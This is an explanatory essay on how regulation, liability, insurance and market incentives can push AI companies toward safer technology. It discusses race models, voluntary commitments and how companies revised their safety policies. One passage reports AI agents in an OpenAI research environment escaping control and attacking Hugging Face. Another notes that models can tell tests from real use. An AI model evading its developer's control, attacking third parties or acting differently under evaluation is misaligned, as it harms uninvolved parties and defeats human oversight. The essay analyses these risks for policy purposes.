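# Using regulation to make AI companies choose safer technology and to avert catastrophe

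## What would it mean to make AI companies choose safety by law?

AI safety regulation uses binding law to make the companies that build or sell artificial intelligence take precautions they might otherwise skip. Much of the recent law concerns general-purpose AI, software that learns patterns from very large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of work, from answering questions to writing and running computer code. A few companies train the most capable general-purpose models, which lawmakers call frontier models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars.

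Until recently, AI companies mostly set their own limits. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. In these documents, a developer says which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A framework begins as a voluntary promise, and the company can usually weaken or drop it and face only some criticism. Breaking a binding duty carries a penalty. Brookings, a US research institute, describes California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) as the point at which a patchwork of self-regulation turned into statutory duties. The European Union has both the AI Act's binding rules and a voluntary AI Pact, which invites companies to meet the Act's key obligations, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

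### Safer products and a lower chance of catastrophe

Laws of this kind aim, often in the same text, to make products safer, with fewer errors, less misuse and fewer injured users, and to lower the chance of catastrophe. Lawmakers included both aims in the opening findings of SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full. They write of protecting consumers and, a few lines later, of AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

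*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives an example of an everyday product failure. Several competing travel agencies offer their customers a chatbot. A customer asks about cancelling a booking, the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice, and the agency's reputation suffers. Errors like this are small and frequent, so an agency can count them and reduce them with more training on similar questions. In Tsoy's mathematical model, accidents rise in step with the amount of text the chatbot handles and fall as safety training grows. The model expressly excludes catastrophic risk.

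Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm, such as mass deaths or damage in the billions of dollars. Existential risk is its extreme, the loss of humanity or its future. A statute needs a firmer line than that, and California's falls at the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The risk has to be foreseeable and material, and the model has to do one of three things:

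- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Brookings summarizes the threshold for human harm as "more than fifty deaths", but serious injuries count too. The harm must also come from a "single incident", so a million small frauds that added up to several billion dollars would presumably fall outside the definition.

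An event in July 2026 shows why this is a separate target from product safety. AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, got out of a research environment at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI acknowledged the attack, as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI and whose claims are still allegations, gives a fuller account. It alleges that hundreds of agents took part over roughly two and a half days, and that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them while experimenting. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that it had not intended any of the models involved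 for public release, and it described the most capable one as an "internal-only prototype".

The attack was not a catastrophe, but it combined two items on California's list, an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control. The models that carried it out were not on sale, so a law that perfected every chatbot on the market would not have prevented it. Perfect containment at OpenAI, in turn, would not have helped the traveller with the cancelled booking. Some precautions do serve both aims. For example, a model that refuses to assist with crime is a better product and a less useful weapon.

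### Who bears the cost

The two cases also differ in who bears the harm. When the chatbot misleads a customer, the customer can complain and book elsewhere next time, so the agency bears a good part of the damage. Hugging Face, however, had no part in OpenAI's experiment. The cost to it was what economists call an externality, a cost that a company's decision imposes on people who have no part in the transaction. The Attorney General of California similarly argues that businesses and members of the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe tests. Bengio and colleagues give a more intimate example, the victims of sexual images that someone else makes with an AI system without their consent.

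A precaution might cost a developer $10 million and prevent an expected $50 million of harm, of which only $5 million would have fallen on the developer. Skipping it saves the developer money but leaves society as a whole $40 million worse off. A developer can make this choice without malice or ignorance, by correctly weighing the costs it bears itself. A regulator who wants a different decision has to change those costs or require the precaution.

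The amount of harm a company doesn't pay for probably varies with the kind of accident. For this reason, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of compulsory insurance for frontier AI, separates frequent, minor product accidents from catastrophic ones.

That study finds far less evidence that companies take too little care over frequent, minor accidents. If that is right, the argument for intervening is strongest for rare, enormous accidents.

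### The chain from model provider to user

An AI product usually passes through several hands. A model provider trains a general-purpose model and offers it to others. A deploying firm builds that model into its own product or operations, as the travel agency did, and a user then puts the result to work. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, add a fourth party, the recipient, who experiences what the AI does without having had any part in producing it. Hugging Face was a recipient. (European law uses some of these words differently. In the AI Act a "deployer" is roughly what Reed and colleagues call a user, and a firm that builds a product on someone else's model can itself be a "provider".)

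Knowledge and control are divided among the providers, deploying firms and users along this chain. Reed and colleagues point out that providers know of limitations and failures in their models but not how customers will use them. Deploying firms adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs, often with less technical skill. Users understand their own purposes best but may never hear of a defect that the provider has already found. Development is also shared. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes providers supplying the base model and the computing infrastructure to adapt it, while deploying firms contribute specialised data and expertise.

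A rule can therefore apply at several points. The earliest is while the provider is training a model or using it internally. The next is release, which for some models is the last good opportunity, because a provider cannot recall a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) after publishing them. After release, a rule can govern particular uses, such as sorting job applications, or place duties on professional users, such as banks.

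Tsoy's model makes the difference between two of these points precise. Let *n* be the provider's safety training and *k* the deploying firm's own, both in numbers of training examples. The safety of the finished product then depends on

*k* + *n*^ρ, with ρ between 0 and 1.

The exponent is there because the provider's general examples carry over imperfectly to the firm's particular task. With ρ at one half, 10,000 examples from the provider help a travel agency as much as 100 of its own. But the provider's examples help every firm that uses the model, while the agency's help only the agency. A legal minimum on the finished product applies to the whole sum and doesn't specify who must do the work. A minimum on the model applies only to *n*, so the provider must meet it.

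The best point to regulate depends on the danger. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that some risks, such as a model's capacity to generate prohibited content, are easier to handle in the model than through overlapping safeguards at every downstream firm. Reed and colleagues doubt that any one party can bear full responsibility, since it would then answer for matters outside its knowledge and control. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly argues that recording a downstream firm as a system's owner does not make it responsible for layers it cannot control. A prototype that never leaves the laboratory has no deploying firm or outside user, so a rule must apply to the provider to have any effect.

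### The instruments

Governments have seven main kinds of instrument to choose from, and most proposals combine several.

- A safety floor is a minimum level of safety that the law requires of a product or a developer. If it demands a result that existing technology cannot yet deliver at acceptable cost, it is a technology-forcing rule.
- A disclosure duty makes a company publish or report what it knows, such as test results or accidents. It does not itself require a safer model, and depends on customers, investors or officials acting on what they read.
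- An independent audit is an examination of a developer's models or safety practices by an outside body. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) presents compulsory audits as a hedge in case market pressure proves too weak, and concedes that they could burden developers without a matching gain in safety.
- Licensing forbids a company to release a model, or even to build it, until a regulator approves. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, includes licences for high-risk systems among the options open to policymakers.
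- Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. Under strict liability the injured person need not prove carelessness; the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends this to makers of defective software and components.
- Compulsory insurance obliges a company to hold cover for harm it may cause. An insurer that expects to pay has a reason to charge careless clients more.
- A subsidy uses public money to make safety work cheaper for the company that does it.

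Safety floors, licences, and most audits and disclosure duties apply before harm occurs. They require somebody to judge in advance which precautions are worth having, when the developer knows far more about its model than the regulator does. Liability applies after harm, when a court can examine what happened. It still influences earlier decisions, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them. That influence weakens when a claimant cannot trace the harm to its source, or when the company is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages it could cause. Liability could not be enforced after an existential catastrophe, because there would be no court or claimant. Insurance belongs partly to both groups, since the company buys it before any harm and the insurer pays afterwards.

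California's lawsuit against OpenAI responds to harm that has already happened, although the state also wants an injunction, a court order governing future conduct. *Law at the Speed of AI* treats the case as a test of whether laws written for human conduct can deal with breaches by AI agents. The case also makes the distinction between voluntary promises and legal duties less clear, because the Attorney General alleges that OpenAI's public assurances about monitoring and secure testing, which may have been voluntary, were misleading.

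### Three links from rule to risk

For any of these instruments to avert catastrophe by making companies choose safer technology, the rule has to change the company's choice, the choice has to make the technology safer, and the safer technology has to lower catastrophic risk. If each step had a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all three holding would be about 34%. A rule can also help without changing what companies choose. For example, a prompt report of a serious incident may let a government warn hospitals or banks. But that benefit comes from informing the government, and the argument for it needs separate evidence.

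A rule changes a company's choice only if it requires something the company would not have done anyway. In Tsoy's model, a floor below the level firms already reach doesn't change their investment, while a very strict one may lead them to give up the technology or drive the provider out of the market. Enforcement also matters, because a company that expects a fine smaller than the cost of complying has a commercial reason to pay the fine instead.

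A company could spend heavily to pass the tests the law prescribes, comply in good faith, and choose the model with the better score, yet still end up with one that is no safer than the alternative. Bengio and colleagues report that test results before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves in real use, and that models can tell a test from ordinary work more often than before.

The last link, from safer technology to a lower risk of catastrophe, is the easiest to take for granted because "safer" can refer to different risks. A travel agency's chatbot can give fewer wrong answers every year while its provider tests more powerful prototypes with the safeguards off. Whether a rule reduces catastrophic risk depends on which models it covers, at what stage of development, and whether the resulting precautions work against weapons assistance, unsupervised attacks and loss of control.

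## When does profit reward safety, and when does it not?

Even without regulation, companies probably take a good deal of care to prevent ordinary product failures. A travel agency that loses bookings because of a bad chatbot will pay more for a reliable one, so providers have a reason to build one.

Economists usually treat this kind of safety as part of a product's quality. Customers pay less for a product they can see is risky, so the maker loses money on the defect even if nobody sues. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites the law and economics scholars Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, who argue that this pressure can partly or wholly replace liability when the victims are customers. The article applies the idea to hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. Hallucinations have probably slowed the use of AI in core financial work, and a company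 that got rid of them would gain a substantial advantage over its rivals.

Even here the pressure has limits. The less customers can see of a product's safety, the further care tends to fall below the best level. A good reputation can stand in for the missing information, but it does so less well as competitors multiply or their products become more alike. Research with a large upfront cost also pays off less when competition leaves each company with fewer sales to spread it over. (The article's author works for a company that insures AI and argues for compulsory insurance, but these points come from an older literature on product liability.)

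### Do business buyers choose safer models?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has built much of its brand on safety, so its sales can help show whether profit rewards safety. The best single piece of evidence is in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (Kahn, 2025). An executive at Salesforce, a business software company, told Kahn that customers had pushed Salesforce towards Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure. The push was strongest in finance and health care, where a leak or an error does the most damage.

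Yet Kahn also found that Claude won business customers largely because it did their tasks better, especially writing code. The design software company Figma chose it for one product because of its code. The drug maker Novo Nordisk used it to cut the time needed to prepare clinical trial reports from at least 12 weeks to about 10 or 15 minutes. Rival models were considerably cheaper at the time, but most businesses were willing to pay extra for even a slight gain in accuracy, so the premium was mainly for better work. Anthropic's executives reply that reliability and safety are nearly inseparable, which is fair mainly for failures that customers notice.

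Market shares can't establish whether buyers reward safety either. In a survey of large companies by the venture capital firm a16z, 44% were using Anthropic's models in production, a share that had risen more since May 2025 than any other frontier developer's. OpenAI still received about 56% of spending. The leading provider varied by use, which again suggests that buyers were comparing performance task by task.

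Buyers give safety more weight when surveys ask them directly. Of the 876 decision-makers that the research firm Futurum Group polled on their criteria for choosing an AI vendor, 52% named expertise, 51% data handling and privacy, and 45% price. Senior US executives told the professional services firm EY (2026) that they would accept higher overheads and slower rollouts to secure their data and govern autonomous systems. In a survey that Fortune (2026) described, business users had almost no tolerance for errors in finance, legal work and compliance. Many also doubted that they would renew even the tools they used daily, so a vendor that disappoints them can lose the account quickly.

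Sellers don't seem to have fully caught up with buyers' concerns about safety. In *AI Vendor Race*, an analysis for the research firm Gartner, Lee (2026) reports that technology chief executives ranked AI security and risk lowest among their urgent priorities. Lee thinks this is a commercial mistake, because good safeguards remove buyers' objections and make sales faster.

Experiments with real money are more convincing than polls, because it is easy to tell a pollster that safety matters. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) reports an experiment in which 610 people used a simulated online shop that offered to personalise their purchases with AI. They then stated what they would pay for a label revealing whether future AI systems had data security problems, under rules that gave them a financial reason to answer truthfully. On average they offered slightly more than the theoretically correct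 amount, whereas earlier research had suggested that people pay little for privacy. But the label in the experiment was perfectly accurate, and no such label exists for most AI risks.

Almost all of this evidence concerns errors and data. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), for example, asked consumers to choose between plans that differed in price, human review of conversations, use of conversations for training, and sponsored answers. None of these studies tested whether buyers would pay more to a provider that contains its prototypes well. Most probably wouldn't pay much more, because each buyer would bear the full cost of the premium but share the benefit with everyone on Earth.

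### How much safety an unregulated market supplies

Tsoy works out what happens when deploying firms do want safety and a provider can charge for it. One provider serves several competing firms, such as the travel agencies, and they make their decisions in this order:

1. The provider chooses its amount of safety training, *n*.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over the fee for using the model.
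3. Each firm chooses how much safety training of its own, *k*, to add.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and customer demand sets the prices.

Each player anticipates later moves, so Tsoy solves the game backwards from the last move. Only the deploying firms suffer directly from an accident, but the provider also gains from safety because firms will pay a higher fee for a safer model.

A firm's cost for each unit it produces is

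*c* = *a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β.

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and *b* is the extra cost of accidents when safety training is minimal. The brackets contain the combined safety training of the provider and the firm, and the exponent β determines how fast accidents fall as training grows. If β is one half, increasing the combined total a hundredfold, from 100 examples to 10,000, cuts the accident cost tenfold, from a tenth of *b* to a hundredth. Because of these diminishing returns, at some point another example costs more than it saves.

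Each firm therefore has a target for the combined total:

*k*ₘ = (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1+β)),

where λ is the price of one more training example and *A* measures how much profit the firm loses when its unit cost rises. The firm adds whatever is needed to bring the provider's contribution up to the target. If the provider already exceeds it, the firm adds nothing.

Competition raises this target above the level that would maximise the combined profit of the provider and the firms. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand and take customers from the agency next door. It counts those customers as a gain, but for the industry they are only a transfer. When every agency trains harder for the same reason, they cancel out much of each other's advantage and are left with the bill. In Tsoy's formulas, a firm values a cut in its costs more highly than the industry does by a factor of

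(2 + γ(*m* − 2)) / (2 − γ),

where *m* is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With five agencies and γ at one half, the factor is about 2.3. If β is also one half, each agency aims for about 76% more safety training than would be best for industry profit.

That is not necessarily too much for the public. When customers' benefit from cheaper and more plentiful services is counted, the same five agencies fall slightly short of the best level, though they would overshoot it if their products were more alike. This measure still omits the direct harm that accidents do to customers. Including that harm can raise the best level, because training prevents accidents, or lower it, because cheaper services are used more, which creates more chances for accidents. More competitors also leave each firm with fewer sales, which lowers its target. Tsoy's result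 therefore does not show that competition makes AI safe in general.

The provider, by contrast, collects only the share of the gain from its training that it can win in bargaining. Suppose it gets half, through a flat subscription, and ρ is one half. Then, as long as the agencies are still adding training of their own, the provider does only a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry.

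The agencies would jointly be better off paying the provider to do more safety training. But each bargains alone, over a model the provider has already trained, and an agency that paid extra would also improve its rivals' chatbots. When the agencies do some of the safety training themselves, the shortfall wastes money, because five firms each buy training that the provider could have done once. It doesn't make the product less safe, because the agencies top up to the same target regardless. When the provider does all the safety work, a shortfall does lower safety. But competition among the agencies tends to reduce that shortfall, because they will pay more for a safer model than the industry as a whole would. Tsoy therefore concludes only that the provider *may* invest too little.

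Tsoy argues that adding rival providers would lower the fees but leave safety investment about the same, as long as switching models is costly for firms. A safety floor would change that investment, with effects that depend on where in the chain it applies.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk, and the formula for *c* would describe it poorly. In the formula, accidents fall smoothly with training, and the firm that has them bears their cost. A catastrophe may never have happened before, so there may be no record showing how much a precaution helps. Most of the harm would also fall on people who were not customers. Tsoy further assumes that AI never lets one firm drive its competitors out of the market, but the prospect of doing so is part of what makes a race dangerous.

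### When most of the harm falls on others

Let *x* be what a company spends each year on preventing a catastrophe, and *p*(*x*) the chance that one happens anyway. The company would itself lose *h*, in lost sales, a lower share price and whatever damages it really had to pay. Society as a whole, including the company, would lose *H*. A company that cares only about profit chooses *x* to minimise

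*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*,

while the best choice for society minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)*H*.

The two choices are the same if *h* equals *H*. If *h* is much smaller, the company stops spending much sooner. In the following invented example, the catastrophe would cost society $100 billion, and the company would bear $3 billion of that.

| Yearly spending on prevention | Yearly chance of catastrophe | Spending plus expected loss, for the company | Spending plus expected loss, for society |
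|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1 in 100 | $30 million | $1,000 million |
| $10 million | 1 in 200 | $25 million | $510 million |
| $100 million | 1 in 1,000 | $103 million | $200 million |
| $500 million | 1 in 2,000 | $501.5 million | $550 million |

The company spends $10 million on precautions because its own total costs are lowest at that level. Spending $100 million would cost it another $90 million and reduce its own expected loss by only $12 million, although it would spare society $400 million. The company's choice leaves the risk of catastrophe at five times the best level for society. But society would not want it to spend $500 million, because the last precautions would cost more than the harm they prevent.

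How large *h* is in practice is open to dispute. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* put Anthropic's value at $965 billion on the basis of its latest funding round. Owners of a company worth that much have a great deal to lose from a disaster with its name on it, so for a $100 billion accident *h* could be well above the $3 billion in the example. For harm on the scale of a pandemic it would still be a small part of the total, because owners cannot lose more than the company is worth. (Courts face the same ceiling when they award damages, which is the judgment-proof problem.)

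Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, shows that a company can be well aware of *H* and still have to report to investors on *h*. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the filing's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the filing's 335 pages cover risk factors, meaning things that could hurt shareholders' investments. One is that models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures, leading to safety incidents, regulatory intervention or damage to the company's reputation.

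Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. The complaint is reasonable, but it applies more to securities law than to Anthropic. The law requires companies to disclose risks to investors, and a company has no commercial reason to volunteer an estimate of the harm it won't pay for.

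Some benefits of safety also go to companies that didn't pay for them. Rivals can copy a published method for controlling AI systems. A company that prevents a disaster also protects its competitors but cannot charge them for it. After one bad accident, customers and governments may turn against the whole industry. Ortutay found that Anthropic, in its filing, treats a serious incident involving any developer's frontier AI as a risk to its own business.

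*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues for these reasons that the market probably undersupplies exploratory safety research, which might yield new ways of building controllable systems. It cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. When the question listed biased decisions among its examples of such research, 70% still wanted higher priority, but fewer answered "much more". The article interprets this as evidence that work on catastrophic risks is the most neglected part of safety research. This evidence is suggestive, but the survey measured opinions about priorities rather than what companies spend.

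### Why a race can defeat caution

The executives of an AI company would die in a human extinction like everyone else, so they would bear the full loss themselves and the externality might disappear. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed that competitors may take large risks even then.

In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team values a rival's success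 as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team trims its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. Against this, the team might have won anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster for nothing. That costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop trimming when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

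*s* = μ/(*en*).

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. When μ and *e* are both 1, the chance is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Each team would prefer that all of them slowed down, but a team that slows down alone mostly makes it more likely that a less careful team wins.

Under the formula, halving the enmity between five teams lowers the risk from 80% to 60%, and so does doubling μ, which makes skill count for more relative to corner-cutting. With two teams, either change eliminates the risk. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging teams into joint projects and steering research towards methods that offer little reward for taking risks. They also mention agreements to take more care than the race would otherwise produce. A law requiring a minimum *s* would have much the same effect, provided it covered every serious competitor.

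The model's least expected result is that information about capabilities can increase the risk. Take two teams with full enmity and μ at 2. If they know nothing about capabilities, there is no risk. If each knows only its own, the risk is 33%, because a team that finds itself weak cuts corners to keep up. If each knows both, the risk is 42%, because a leader with a close rival skimps on precautions to stay ahead. When enmity and μ are both low, however, full information can be safer than private information. And when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can lower the risk, because a weak team is then unlikely to win even if it cuts corners. The information in the model is about capability, not safety practices, so the result is no argument against making companies publish those practices.

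These percentages are not forecasts, and the AI industry differs from the model. The model has one race with one prize, whereas Kahn describes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google repeatedly overtaking each other on leaderboards in 2025. A company that expects another chance next month has less reason to take risks to win this one. But companies cut corners because of what they believe about the prize, and Anthropic's reasoning, as Mowshowitz (2026) describes it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, is very close to that of a team in the model. He reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that the business will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. He also concludes that Anthropic will slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort.

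Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company is under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work makes this harder (Fortune, 2026). A young company that depends on investors may also fear falling behind this year far more than it fears a rare disaster in a later year.

Competition increases safety spending in Tsoy's model and eliminates it in the race model because the two make different assumptions about what a precaution does for the company that takes it. In Tsoy's market, safety training makes the product cheaper to run and easier to sell. In the race, precautions only slow the company down. Real companies take both kinds of precaution. Training a model to stop inventing facts helps to win customers, while delaying its release for three months of further tests gives rivals three more months to develop theirs. Morningstar tells investors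 in Anthropic that safety is central to the company's brand, but also advises them to watch whether stronger safeguards slow its releases or limit what it can earn from its most capable models.

### Which kinds of safety the market pays for

Some safeguards against catastrophe also give customers something they want. Kahn reports that many business customers find Claude harder to manipulate into explaining how to make a biological weapon, revealing company secrets or producing hate speech. When a bank pays for a model that protects its secrets, the public also gets some protection from biological weapons. AI companies have a much weaker incentive to build safeguards that offer customers nothing they want.

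The market pays fairly well for:

- fewer errors in work that the customer can check, such as code and financial reports;
- protection of the customer's own data, and control over AI agents inside the customer's own systems;
- resistance to misuse that would embarrass or injure the buyer.

It pays something, but often too little, for:

- precautions that buyers care about and have no way to verify;
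- general safety training by the provider, when the provider collects only part of the gain;
- research that competitors can copy, and care that protects the reputation of the whole industry.

It pays little or nothing for:

- containment of models that a company uses only internally;
- spending on rare disasters beyond the share of the loss that the company would bear;
- delaying or withholding a capable model while rivals carry on.

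## What have AI companies done when safety was costly and voluntary?

AI companies have often promised precautions that the market barely pays for, usually in public and with no law behind the promise.

The first large set of promises dates from 2023, when the White House obtained eight commitments from leading AI companies, including testing models before release, sharing information about dangers and protecting model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on these commitments. A company earned a point only if its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

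Companies scored lowest on protecting the weights of unreleased models, a precaution that customers can't see. They averaged 17%, and 11 of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. Some of those 11 mostly don't develop models, and a company may guard its weights well without disclosing how, since the details could help a thief. So the scores measure what outsiders can verify, which may be less than what companies did. They also can't show that the promises changed anything, because a company might have tested its models anyway. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which were often vague and came with no way to monitor them.

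### How OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote their policies

Developers' own safety frameworks are more specific, which makes it easier to see when a company changes its commitments. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of dangerous capability, one of which is biological and chemical. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

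The clause requires OpenAI to first confirm that the risks have really changed. OpenAI must also announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds, because once one company has released a model that helps people make a weapon, a second may add little to the total. Each further developer could then honestly conclude that relaxing its own safeguards made hardly any difference. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, and of a separate change that made it optional to test models for their potential to spread disinformation.

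Anthropic started from a stricter position. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set the safeguards required at each level of capability. Anthropic said, as quoted by PC Gamer, that the system would require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes a log of the changes since then, and the table gives some of the main ones. In the table, "ASL-3" is a set of stricter safeguards, meant mainly to stop people with modest resources from getting a model's help with chemical or biological weapons.

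| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full testing after six months of accumulated improvements to a model, instead of three | The shorter interval made teams test often rather than well |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse by outsiders is the likelier route to harm |
| February 2026 | No unconditional promise to pause | One company's pause might not make the world safer |
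| April 2026 | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request outside reviews of its risk reports | None given in the log |
| July 2026 | At least 200 employees see the fully unredacted risk reports, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Some of the information is too sensitive for a growing company |

Some of these changes strengthened the policy, and several look like ordinary learning. The February 2026 change was more fundamental. Anthropic explains that the earlier policy required it to make the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever its rivals did. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others continued, "the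 developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons in its announcement. First, tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped. Third, the safeguards for the most capable models might be impossible for one company to build. The research institute RAND had described its own strictest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic also cited "heightened competition".

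Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither promise covers the most dangerous case, in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing" in that case. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader also has the most reason to skimp on precautions when competition is close.

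Safety promises can collapse when each company's promise depends on its rivals keeping theirs. Suppose five developers would each keep a costly safeguard with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. On average, 4.5 of them would keep it. If each would also drop the safeguard as soon as any other did, all five would keep it with a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 59%, and otherwise none would, so the average would fall to about 3. This dependence is also a reason for optimism about regulation, because a law that made the least careful company keep the safeguard would also lead the other four to keep it.

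The critical essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by Mowshowitz, treats the change as a matter of trust, since Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the revision, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake and prefers ambitious public goals. He may be right about what makes a good internal policy, but employees, customers and legislators could rely on the old commitments in a way that they can't rely on a goal. If Anthropic always meant its promise to depend on competitors, it could have said so in 2023.

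### How outside reviewers grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies from the United States, China and Europe. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Up to 3 June 2026, its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators from published documents, test results and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas against absolute standards, and the institute averaged their grades.

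No company did better than a C+. On a scale where a C is worth 2 points and a B is worth 3, eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives Anthropic 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. Elon Musk's xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. These are the grades that the Future of Life Institute published for the top four:

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
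|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ |

Companies get their best grades for sharing information and their worst for existential safety, which covers their plans for keeping control of far more capable systems. We would expect roughly this pattern if companies did the cheaper things first, though existential safety is also the hardest area technically.

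The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own if they approached a danger line. Some cited competitors' behaviour. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had a durable replacement. The same four companies once banned military uses of their models, but between 2024 and 2026 they gradually reversed this policy and sought defence partnerships.

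The grades are informed opinions. Reviewers chose their own weights, their individual grades are confidential, and some reviewers lead groups that campaign on AI risk. eWeek also points out that a score doesn't certify how safely a particular model performs. The finding about pauses is more reliable because anyone can compare the old and new texts. One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, goes further and says that companies now plan to release systems even if it is "demonstrably unsafe to do so". Anthropic's text drops the guarantee of a pause but keeps the option, so it doesn't go as far as Russell says.

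The companies' best answer to the index, given in Anthropic's policy, is that if one company pauses alone, someone worse could take the lead. Anthropic also argues that its old policy achieved a good deal. Within months of its publication, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, and California, New York and the EU later began to require such documents by law. If Anthropic is right, a voluntary promise can have its largest effect by showing legislators what is feasible.

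### Costs that companies accepted without being forced

AI companies have also sometimes shown restraint. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages over about nine months because it worried about misuse. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid speeding up a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took the lead in the consumer market, so Anthropic's caution probably hurt its business a great deal.

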